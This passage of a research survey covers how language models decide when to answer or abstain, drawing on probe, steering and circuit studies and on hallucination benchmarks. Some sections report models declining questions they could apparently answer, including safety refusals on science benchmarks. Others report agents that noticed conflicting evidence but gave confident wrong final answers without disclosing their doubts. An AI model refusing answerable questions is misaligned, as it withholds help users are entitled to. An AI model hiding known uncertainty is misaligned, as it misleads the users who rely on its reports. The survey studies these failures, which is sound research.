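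The researchers then kept only the questions that one snapshot got right and another got wrong. On these, copied scores did no better than chance (0.50), and always trusting the later snapshot scored 0.63. Output consistency scored 0.73, a confidence estimate trained on early snapshots 0.75, and one trained on the later snapshots 0.80. Both consistency and trained confidence therefore partly reflect real changes in knowledge, not just question difficulty. But the advantage of training on the later snapshots largely disappeared on biomedical questions.

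### Deciding under a stated scoring rule

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer questions and state their confidence, then showed them their answers and let them either submit each one or reply "I don't know". In four models that answered without extended reasoning, stated confidence predicted whether they submitted an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 when the models rated their confidence on a scale of verbal labels, compared with 0.02 for token probability.

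*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, published by Dongsun Moon in November 2026, tested whether open models obey a scoring rule like the one Kalai and colleagues proposed when the prompt states the threshold and the credit for abstaining. The main test used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three post-training stages, for a total of 12 models. In some runs, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the average share of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained.

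| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line greatly increased abstention, but the threshold had little effect. The models abstained slightly less at 90% than at 50%, even though a model following the rule would abstain more. Without the added line, they also sometimes declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. This inconsistency occurred on 13.5% of questions on average and on 40% for one model.

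Abstention was already 93% at the lowest threshold, so it could not rise much. With the added line, four other models abstained on 38% to 66% of questions. Their rates could have risen much further, but they rose by at most 3.4 points.

The models might have failed only because they could not estimate their chance of being right, so Moon supplied that probability in the prompt. The 12 models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two models with 14 billion parameters did better, at 0.46 for Qwen3 and 0.31 for Microsoft's Phi-4, but even they barely changed how often they abstained on their own answers when the threshold rose. In three families the larger model responded more to the supplied probability, which is slight evidence that size helps with applying a rule.

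Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, using P(True) scores corrected with graded answers. At a threshold of 50%, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. It scored much better than the models did when they decided for themselves whether to answer, with the added line. But the correction did not transfer reliably. When Moon fitted it on trivia and applied it to the more obscure questions of PopQA, the method scored worse at a 75% threshold than abstaining on every question would have.

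Finally, Moon trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to decide for itself whether to answer, using examples at thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold that it had not seen in training. Training on four thresholds corrected the order, with 64% of questions answered at the 30% threshold, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. Yet both versions answered about 93% of questions at the 75% threshold when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words.

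## Signals of knowing and not knowing inside the network

In experiments on transfer, researchers use a model's answers to infer what information it has about its limits. With access to the network, they can also examine the numbers it computes before it answers. If those numbers separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's words do, the model has information about its errors that is missing from its answers.

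### How researchers read and change activations

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from the activations, such as whether the model's answer will be right.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, and these averaged (3, 1) on questions the model gets right and (1, 2) on questions it gets wrong. The difference, (2, −1), is a direction that points from wrong towards right. To score a new question with activations (4, 1), subtract the midpoint of the two averages, (2, 1.5), multiply by the direction and add up:

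score = (4 − 2) × 2 + (1 − 1.5) × (−1) = 4.5

The score is positive, so the probe predicts a right answer.

A researcher using a probe chooses what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds candidate signals without labels. It learns to rebuild each list of activations by adding up a few directions from a very large set. Because it can use only a few at a time, each direction often matches one recognisable thing. Researchers call these directions features and name each one by reading the passages that activate it.

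Neither method shows that the model uses the information. Researchers test this with steering. They add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, or remove the direction, and see whether the output changes.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four categories, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the first and "Michael Joordan" the second.

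The autoencoders were trained on the base models, but the features they found also affected the chat versions. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed that feature's direction from the network, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the known-name feature could make the model invent facts about a player who did not exist. Ferrando and colleagues concluded that chat training had repurposed a mechanism built during pretraining.

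Anthropic researchers found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a more readable approximation of the network, traced which features led to a given output, and checked the result by steering the real model. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name it does not recognise, the model apologises and declines. Their account has three steps:

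1. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model then answers "Basketball".
3. An unfamiliar name does not suppress them, and "unfamiliar name" features strengthen them further.

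When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.

The same pathway can produce hallucinations. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model lacked the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features enough, the model declined to answer.

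This evidence comes from a few worked examples in one model. Lindsey and colleagues had to steer very strongly to get these effects, and strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan. They estimate that their tracing method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how often familiarity misleads a model. They blocked the flow of information from the name in a question to the model's answer. If this changed the model's predictions a lot, a wrong answer, such as that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, came from something the model associates with the name. If it changed them little, the wrong answer was a guess with little connection to the name.

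In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the best probe separated unconnected guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC was only 0.69 for errors based on associations. Using the probability of the answer instead of a probe gave AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.49, respectively. Errors based on associations made up about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular.

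The researchers then trained the model to decline questions on which it had made unconnected guesses. It declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but it also declined 28% of questions that led to association errors and 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly, so it could not tell these two groups apart. Training on association errors instead raised the refusal rate for such questions to only 33%. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly record whether a model is recalling something, not whether it is true. That would help explain why models are poor at detecting the errors they repeat consistently.

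### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a network that determine whether it answers or declines. They tested ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two from each of five families, on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The unanswerable questions had no definitive answer, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or needed several documents, one of which was missing.

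The method had four steps:

1. Before the model wrote anything, the researchers compared its score for the likeliest token that would begin an answer with its score for the likeliest token that would begin a refusal, such as "I don't know". The difference is the margin, and a positive margin predicts an answer. Its sign matched what the model went on to write 97.6% of the time.
2. They split the margin into contributions from the network's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.
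3. They gave each part a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (on), and adjusted the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
4. They repeated the adjustment twice, once with pressure to turn every dial on and once with pressure to turn every dial off. Parts that stayed on despite the pressure are "commitment-promoting", and parts that stayed off are "abstention-promoting". The rest are irrelevant.

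The relevant parts made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each network, with a median of 5.2%. The parts that promote commitment tended to be in earlier layers. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the push to answer builds up first and that a later correction is often too weak to reverse it. Depending on the model, 11% to 41% of unanswerable questions still had a positive margin.

Next, they amplified each kind of part up to threefold. The table shows how often the ten models then declined to answer, on average.

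| Parts amplified | Declined, unanswerable | Declined, answerable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 32.0% | 38 points |
| Commitment-promoting | 58.2% | 21.0% | 37 points |
| Abstention-promoting | 80.3% | 41.5% | 39 points |

Amplifying the parts of the network that promote answering or abstaining changed how often the models declined to answer, but hardly changed how well they chose which questions to decline. Much stronger amplification of the parts that promote answering almost eliminated refusals of answerable questions. Amplifying the parts that promote abstaining, even a thousandfold, did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions.

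Removing the commitment-promoting parts lowered the margin's AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random parts. Removing the abstention-promoting parts lowered it by only 0.03.

These results fit poorly with the idea of a late warning that the network overrides. The dial test keeps a part on if it favours answering more strongly on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so the test itself guarantees that the parts that promote commitment carry information about answerability. The parts that promote abstention seem to act more like general caution on both kinds of question.

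The network contains enough information to make better decisions about when to answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the contributions of the parts in the circuit. It chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for both the model's own margin and a classifier that used the same number of random parts. The classifier declined 13% of answerable questions, down from 32%. Judging by the accuracy figures, it still answered about a quarter of the unanswerable questions, down from 30%, so most of the gain came from avoiding needless refusals.

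The classifiers also beat the margin on two new datasets without further training, by 6.9 points on average, which makes it less likely that they had only learned the style of the original questions. The study does not cover wrong answers to ordinary questions.

### Internal signals and stated confidence

Probes usually detect ordinary errors better than the confidence that models write. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe read the activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. They trained it only on trivia, then compared it with the confidence percentages the models wrote. The table gives AUROCs for two Llama models.

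| Test | 8 billion, stated | 8 billion, probe | 70 billion, stated | 70 billion, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.502 | 0.804 | 0.580 | 0.826 |
| Birth years | 0.499 | 0.722 | 0.594 | 0.708 |
| Countries of cities | 0.500 | 0.732 | 0.694 | 0.880 |
| Olympic medals | 0.500 | 0.680 | 0.665 | 0.770 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.623 | 0.858 | 0.913 | 0.835 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.540 | 0.534 | 0.598 | 0.499 |

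The probe did best on all the factual tests but was no better than chance on word problems, perhaps because success there depends on reasoning that the model has not yet done. Some of the signal is question difficulty. On trivia, a classifier given only the question's text did better than the 8-billion-parameter model's probe (0.852), but it did worse on cities (0.663), so the probe also picks up something specific to the model. Questions to which models replied "I don't know" had the lowest probe scores, lower than those they got wrong.

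*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found a similar gap between stated and internal confidence in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered questions about degraded images. Its stated confidence averaged 0.87 to 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even the one in which it was right 22% of the time, but its internal confidence detected errors with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.99.

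*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model that predicts future events. When it stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. A probe of the model's internal activations was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, probes beat stated confidence in all three subject areas tested, though only modestly in mathematics.

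These comparisons favour probes, because probes are trained on graded answers and the model's stated confidence usually is not. The internal signal is also not always more informative than the model's confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as the model's calibrated confidence (0.62).

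A probe can also detect an error in a model's reasoning without predicting whether the final answer will be wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic. Probes on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters detected the planted errors almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.98), but were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. The models' written confidence collapsed to two values, and the error rate was about the same at both.

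One possible reason for the gap is that a network represents its stated confidence separately from its chance of being right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the two lie along perpendicular directions, so a change in one need not affect the other. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), for example, tries to connect them by fine-tuning reasoning models to write the calibrated score that a probe reads from their activations.

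### What base models already contain

Several studies compared base models with their post-trained versions. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, such as claims about which country a city is in. On the assistant version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, probes trained on the base version were almost as accurate as probes trained on the assistant itself, and sometimes more accurate. The difference was less than four percentage points on all six tests.

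The direction for refusing harmful requests did change. Removing the assistant's own refusal direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, whereas removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. This is only indirect evidence about abstention, because refusing harmful requests differs from admitting ignorance. The study also did not explain why post-training changes confidence. The neurons that researchers had previously linked to confidence were largely the same in both models.

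Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, found that fewer than 0.1% of a network's neurons were enough to predict hallucinations. They trained classifiers on six assistants, using questions that each model always got right or always got wrong in ten attempts. The same classifiers detected hallucinations in the base versions, with AUROCs well above chance. In most of the models, post-training changed these neurons less than it changed the average neuron.

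Amplifying the neurons made the assistants more likely to accept false premises, give up correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. Pretraining therefore seems to give models both a tendency to go along with a question and a signal that the answer may be wrong.

Together with the steering results for Gemma 2, these findings suggest that post-training mostly connects existing signals to refusals. The default pathway in Claude is consistent with this, because it starts from features that respond to the assistant format. When given the sentence about Batkin as plain text to continue, the model named pickleball. But Lindsey and colleagues did not compare the model with its base version, so the "can't answer" features could have formed before or during post-training.

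### Whether the signal grows with size

The best evidence on model size comes from the pairs of models in the commit-abstain study. The table shows how well each model's own margin and the trained classifier separated answerable from unanswerable questions, measured by AUROC.

| Family (billions of parameters) | Margin, smaller | Margin, larger | Classifier, smaller | Classifier, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
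| Qwen 3.5 (4 and 9) | 0.725 | 0.798 | 0.879 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 3 (4 and 12) | 0.722 | 0.854 | 0.807 | 0.889 |
| Llama 3 (3 and 8) | 0.689 | 0.784 | 0.807 | 0.874 |
| Ministral 3 (3 and 14) | 0.790 | 0.848 | 0.874 | 0.877 |
| Phi-4 (4 and 14) | 0.780 | 0.830 | 0.837 | 0.888 |

The larger model did better in every pair on both measures. The margin improved by 0.08 on average and the classifier by 0.05, so the larger models also used more of the information they had. This supports the claim about size, although the evidence covers only post-trained models and unanswerable questions.

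The trend is less clear in larger models. On one of the new datasets, Gemma 3's margin gave the correct choice 64%, 71% and 75% of the time at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For Qwen 3.5, the figures were 64%, 54% and 62% at 4, 9 and 35 billion. The classifier's accuracy stayed between 74% and 77% in both families.

Evidence on ordinary errors is also mixed. Gao and colleagues' classifiers detected more trivia hallucinations in the larger model of each of the three families tested, but on another set of general knowledge questions, detection improved with size only for Llama. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent signal in their only 70-billion-parameter model. However, the probe for that model outperformed the one for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on only three of the six tests, and the two models come from different releases.

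In Gemma 2, steering affected refusals less in the 9-billion-parameter model than in the 2-billion-parameter one, but this difference measures how easily a feature changes behaviour, not how much information it carries.

None of these probe studies compares base models of several sizes with matched pretraining. Kadavath and colleagues had such models, but they obtained P(IK) by fine-tuning rather than by probing unchanged networks. Lindsey and colleagues traced the default "can't answer" pathway in only one model, so no one has compared it across sizes.

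## What released models and agents do

Companies that sell access to their models rarely publish the models' sizes or full training details, so tests of these models cannot isolate the effect of size. The tests can still provide evidence against the claim that humility grows with size. If it did, the most capable models should be best at declining only the questions they would get wrong, whoever made them. Large differences between similarly capable models from different developers, or an abrupt change between generations, would point to training instead.

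### Estimating size from obscure facts

Researchers can roughly estimate a model's undisclosed size from the number of obscure facts it can recall. A model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened, so it has to store it. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about nine bits, and by earlier estimates a network can store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

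Li (2026) built a test on this idea in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, using 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Many ask for the founding year of an institution. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's research area and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author, and allow the model to say if it does not know who the person is. Li set the levels using six reference models, from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question belongs to the third level if the third reference model answers it correctly and the second does not. The seventh level contains questions that none of the six could answer.

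Li then tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to the share of correct answers, and size explained 91% of the variation between models. Release date added almost nothing. If models of a fixed size had gained factual knowledge as quickly as they gained reasoning ability, their accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. It rose by about 0.1, which is indistinguishable from zero.

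Better training recipes have therefore done little to increase how much a model of a given size knows. Larger models know more, but even the best answered only 22 to 28% of the questions at the hardest level, so every model meets many questions it cannot answer. For the three hardest levels, Li calculated the share of each model's failures that were wrong answers rather than refusals.

| Models | Wrong answers as a share of failures |
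|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 98–99% |
| Google's smaller Gemma models | 89–97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% |
| Claude models, on average | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 3–4% |

Size does not explain this pattern. GPT-4.1 was among the most knowledgeable models Li tested, with 77% of the whole test right, yet it almost never declined to answer. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, almost always declined when it could not answer. Li attributes the change between the two generations to safety training.

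### Humility or withheld knowledge

A low share of wrong answers does not prove good judgement, because a model can achieve it by refusing most questions. On the fifth level, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15% and often guessed.

Li's scoring gives no credit for either a refusal or a wrong answer. If Sonnet 4 could answer as many questions correctly as its predecessor and declined only those it would have got wrong, its score would not have changed, but it fell from 72.6% to 51.1%. Either Sonnet 4 can answer fewer questions, or it declined many that it could have answered. Li thinks the second explanation is more likely but accepts that the test cannot settle the question. Asking the declined questions again and requiring a best guess, as Zong and colleagues did in their prompting experiment, would show how many Sonnet 4 would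 get right.

Declining to answer can still be the better policy. For example, an older model might get 45 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong and decline 15, while a newer one gets 14 right and 1 wrong and declines 85. With no penalty for errors, the older model scores 45 and the newer one 14. If each error loses a point, the older model scores 5 and the newer one 13. But a model with perfect judgement about when to answer would give the 45 right answers, decline the rest and score 45 under both rules, so the newer model is cautious but only partly humble.

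A pair of OpenAI models comes closer to that ideal. In its summary of the research by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI compared GPT-5 thinking mini with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA's short factual questions. The newer model got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined to answer 52%, while the older one got 24% right, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. Errors fell by almost two thirds, and accuracy fell by only two points. If the two models know about the same amount, nearly all the extra refusals were on questions that the newer model would have got wrong. Neither model's size is public, but a difference in size seems an unlikely explanation for the drop in errors, because the models' accuracy is so similar.

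### Why the size estimates changed

Li also used the relation between size and accuracy to estimate the sizes of commercial models. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, took a point off for each wrong answer and estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found two serious problems.

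The first was a mismatch between the paper, which allowed a model's score on a level to go below zero, and its code, which raised negative scores to zero. Suppose a model gets 10 of the 200 questions on a hard level right and 150 wrong, and declines 40. Its score should be (10 − 150)/200 = −0.70. A more careful model that gets 10 right and 10 wrong and declines 180 should score 0. The code gave both models 0, so the model that guessed wrongly 150 times scored the same as the one that mostly declined. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess more, and distorted the line Li used to estimate the sizes of large ones.

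Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including 86 about researchers who share a name with someone else. Correcting both problems cut the estimates for the largest commercial models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They take this as evidence that the estimates are unreliable, and do not trust the lower figure either. The finding that newer models have no more knowledge than older models of the same size held up in all their checks.

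Li accepted the criticism and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days. The 15.9-point figure comes from the revised version, which removes 89 faulty questions, drops the penalty and reports ranges, such as an estimated 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

Refusals still distort the size estimates. Under the revised formula, the 21.5-point drop from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 would make the newer model about 22.5 times smaller (10^(21.5/15.9)). The estimate for Claude Opus falls from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, while refusals rise. Researchers therefore cannot use these estimates to test whether larger commercial models decline more, because declining itself lowers the estimate.

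### Charging models for wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test that does charge for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1 point, and a partly right answer or a refusal earns 0. The index is the average score multiplied by 100:

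index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a threshold of 50%. The company also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions a model did not get right.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, with 39% right. Claude Opus 4.1 got 36% right but had the highest index, 4.8, because it made fewer errors. Models that did well on general tests of reasoning and coding often scored poorly on this benchmark. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b both had high hallucination rates, while the older Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had a better index than several more capable models.

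Days later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with an index of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88%, the same rate as two earlier Gemini models. Artificial Analysis took the gain in accuracy as a sign that the model is very large, since accuracy on this test rises strongly with size. If so, the larger model was much more accurate but no better at declining questions it could not answer correctly.

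In the spring of 2026, some leading models still often gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 57%, but it scored only 20 on the benchmark's index, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore got 37% of the questions wrong and rarely declined to answer.

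In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) leaderboard with an index of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The table converts the published figures for seven models into approximate results per 100 questions.

| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
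|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Original | 16 | 22 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Original | 36 | 31 | 33 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | Original | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 53 | 40 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59 | 5 | 36 |

Gemini 4 Carbon gave about nine fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones than Claude Fable 5.1. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

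The change in Google's models is even more striking. In about a year, wrong answers fell from 40 per 100 questions to 5, while right answers rose slightly on a harder set of questions. Gemini 4 Carbon may still decline some questions it could answer, but its caution did not come with a large loss of right answers, as Sonnet 4's apparently did. The hallucination rate stayed at 88% from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, even as accuracy rose sharply, and then dropped to 11%. A gradual effect of scale would be unlikely to produce that sequence. A change in training is a more natural explanation, though Google could have changed both scale and training.

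Smaller or less capable models can also have low hallucination rates. Grok 4.20 trailed the leading models by nine points on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, yet it set a record on AA-Omniscience by giving wrong answers in only about a fifth of the cases where it lacked the right one, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. A later edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about one billion parameters. A model that small must know very few of the answers, and it can reach that rate by declining nearly every question. It can easily recognize what it doesn't know on this test, as could the model in OpenAI's example that knows no Māori.

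### Long answers

The tests described so far require a word, a date or a name as an answer. Researchers in Switzerland and Germany built a benchmark called HalluHard from three-turn conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. They checked whether the sources a model cited existed and whether they supported its claims. Larger models hallucinated less. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives hallucination rates of 85.1% for GPT-5 nano and 71.8% for GPT-5, and of 79.5%, 65.6% and 60% for Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, from smallest to largest.

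These figures suggest that size reduces errors, but they are not evidence of greater humility, because the theory of pretraining predicts that reduction even for models that never decline to answer. GPT-5 nano almost never gave a wrong answer on Li's short questions when it lacked the right one, but it hallucinated more than any other model in its family in long conversations. A short question about an unfamiliar person gives a model one clear chance to decline, whereas a page of legal advice contains dozens of claims, and the model would have to check its confidence in each.

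Web search cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from about 60% to 30%. Invented references on research questions fell from 38.6% to 7%. Claims that the cited source did not support fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5%.

### Fourteen models and a simple capability check

Şenol and colleagues tried to separate humility from ability more directly. Their Epistemic Honesty Quotient, published in September 2026, comes from 3,000 questions in four equal groups:

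- questions about invented people, places and works;
- questions about events after the model's training;
- questions about true but very obscure facts;
- questions about a document from which the researchers had removed the answer.

The quotient is a weighted sum of three scores. Restraint, weighted 0.30, is the share of responses in which the model declines or hedges. The second score, weighted 0.45, is the share of responses that are not flat wrong answers. The third, weighted 0.25, is 1 minus the expected calibration error (ECE) of the confidence the model reports for its flat answers. GPT-5.4 mini scores 0.28, 0.37 and 0.63, which gives a quotient of about 0.41.

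| Model | Restraint | Calibration | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The 14 models scored between 0.31 and 0.81 on the quotient. To check that low scores did not just reflect weak models, Şenol and colleagues put the missing answers back into 259 of the documents and asked the questions again. The models answered 99.2% of them correctly, and none made more than five mistakes. GPT-5.4 mini got all 259 right but ranked twelfth on the quotient.

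The check rules out only a very basic inability, since almost any modern model can find a fact in a short text. It leaves open whether knowledge or reasoning ability affects the quotient. The models' restraint on the altered documents was selective, since in 95.8% of the matched pairs they held back when the answer was missing and gave it when it was there. The other three groups of questions have no such control, so a model could do well on them by being cautious about everything.

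All four Claude models ranked highest, including Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of Anthropic's 2024 generation. That ranking is much easier to explain by developer than by size. Some of the lead may come from the scoring, though. A rule-based program classified the responses, and two people who labelled a sample of 560 by hand found more restraint than the program had. The program missed less restraint in Claude's responses than in those of other models, by about 0.12 on the restraint score, which could account for roughly a quarter of the average gap of about 0.41 between Claude and the rest. With the human labels, the four Claude models still ranked highest.

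Newer models did better than older ones in all four pairs available for comparison, by 0.05 on average. With only four pairs, even a four-for-four result has a one-in-eight probability of arising by chance in a two-sided test.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with ignorance

A released model may also decline a question because a safety rule forbids answering it. *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 very hard questions from experts, and Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of them. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* attributes such refusals to Anthropic's protective policies. The model still scored 53%, the highest score recorded on the exam at the time.

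The effect was much larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Fable 5 came second with 93% when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When those refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 56% and came 94th. A test that puts all refusals into one category would misclassify many of these as admissions of ignorance. Researchers can avoid this mistake by recording the reason for each refusal, as Meng and colleagues did with separate labels for not knowing and for safety.

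Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration by asking for a confidence score with each answer. When the exam appeared in early 2025, the leading models got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 70%. Accuracy has since risen, which can shrink those errors by itself, as it did in Shen's tests of small models. A lower calibration error on this exam therefore suggests better judgement only if confidence also better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

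### Agents that meet conflicting evidence

An agent takes many steps, such as searching the web or running code, before it gives a final answer. Users often read only that answer, so doubts that arise along the way help them only if the agent includes them. Sun and colleagues tested whether agents report such doubts when the evidence conflicts with what the underlying model believes.

They ran five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. One group of tasks supplied two passages that contradicted each other. The others came from three sets of demanding research tasks, GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp, in which conflicts arise as the agent works. From these, Sun and colleagues chose the questions on which the model, without tools, gave a wrong answer and then stood by it when asked to reconsider. The researchers scored three behaviours:

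- **Identify.** The agent notes a specific conflict or missing fact while it works.
- **Solve.** It then makes a new tool call and finishes properly, without repeating itself or running out of steps.
- **Escalate.** When its final answer is wrong, it tells the user about a specific uncertainty.

Agents often noticed a conflict but did not mention it in their final answers. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the study's best identification score on BrowseComp, 90%, but acknowledged no uncertainty in any of its wrong final answers there. Across all combinations of agent and task, the rate of admitted uncertainty fell from about 38% where accuracy was low to under 10% where it was high.

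Accurate agents have already resolved the easier conflicts, so their remaining errors may be the ones that look most like right answers. This could explain the trend without success making agents overconfident. Some of the data points are also very noisy. Claude Code attempted only 11 GAIA questions of this kind and got about nine right, so its 50% admission rate there seems to rest on a single answer. The measure is also strict, since a plain "I don't know" does not count unless the agent names the conflict or an alternative answer. Three human annotators agreed with one another on 85% of these judgements, and the language model that did the scoring matched their majority on 72%.

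Sun and colleagues then added a short instruction to each agent's prompt, telling the agent to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, report any remaining uncertainty, and still give a final answer. The table shows the results on MoNaCo, whose questions require information from many documents.

| Agent and model | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy, added instruction | Admitted uncertainty when wrong, usual prompt | Admitted uncertainty when wrong, added instruction |
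|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 30.1% | 23.2% | 1.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 3.7% | 13.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen-Agent, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters | 26.9% | 25.9% | 16.7% | 44.9% |
| ToolOrchestra, Nemotron with 8 billion parameters | 30.2% | 11.1% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

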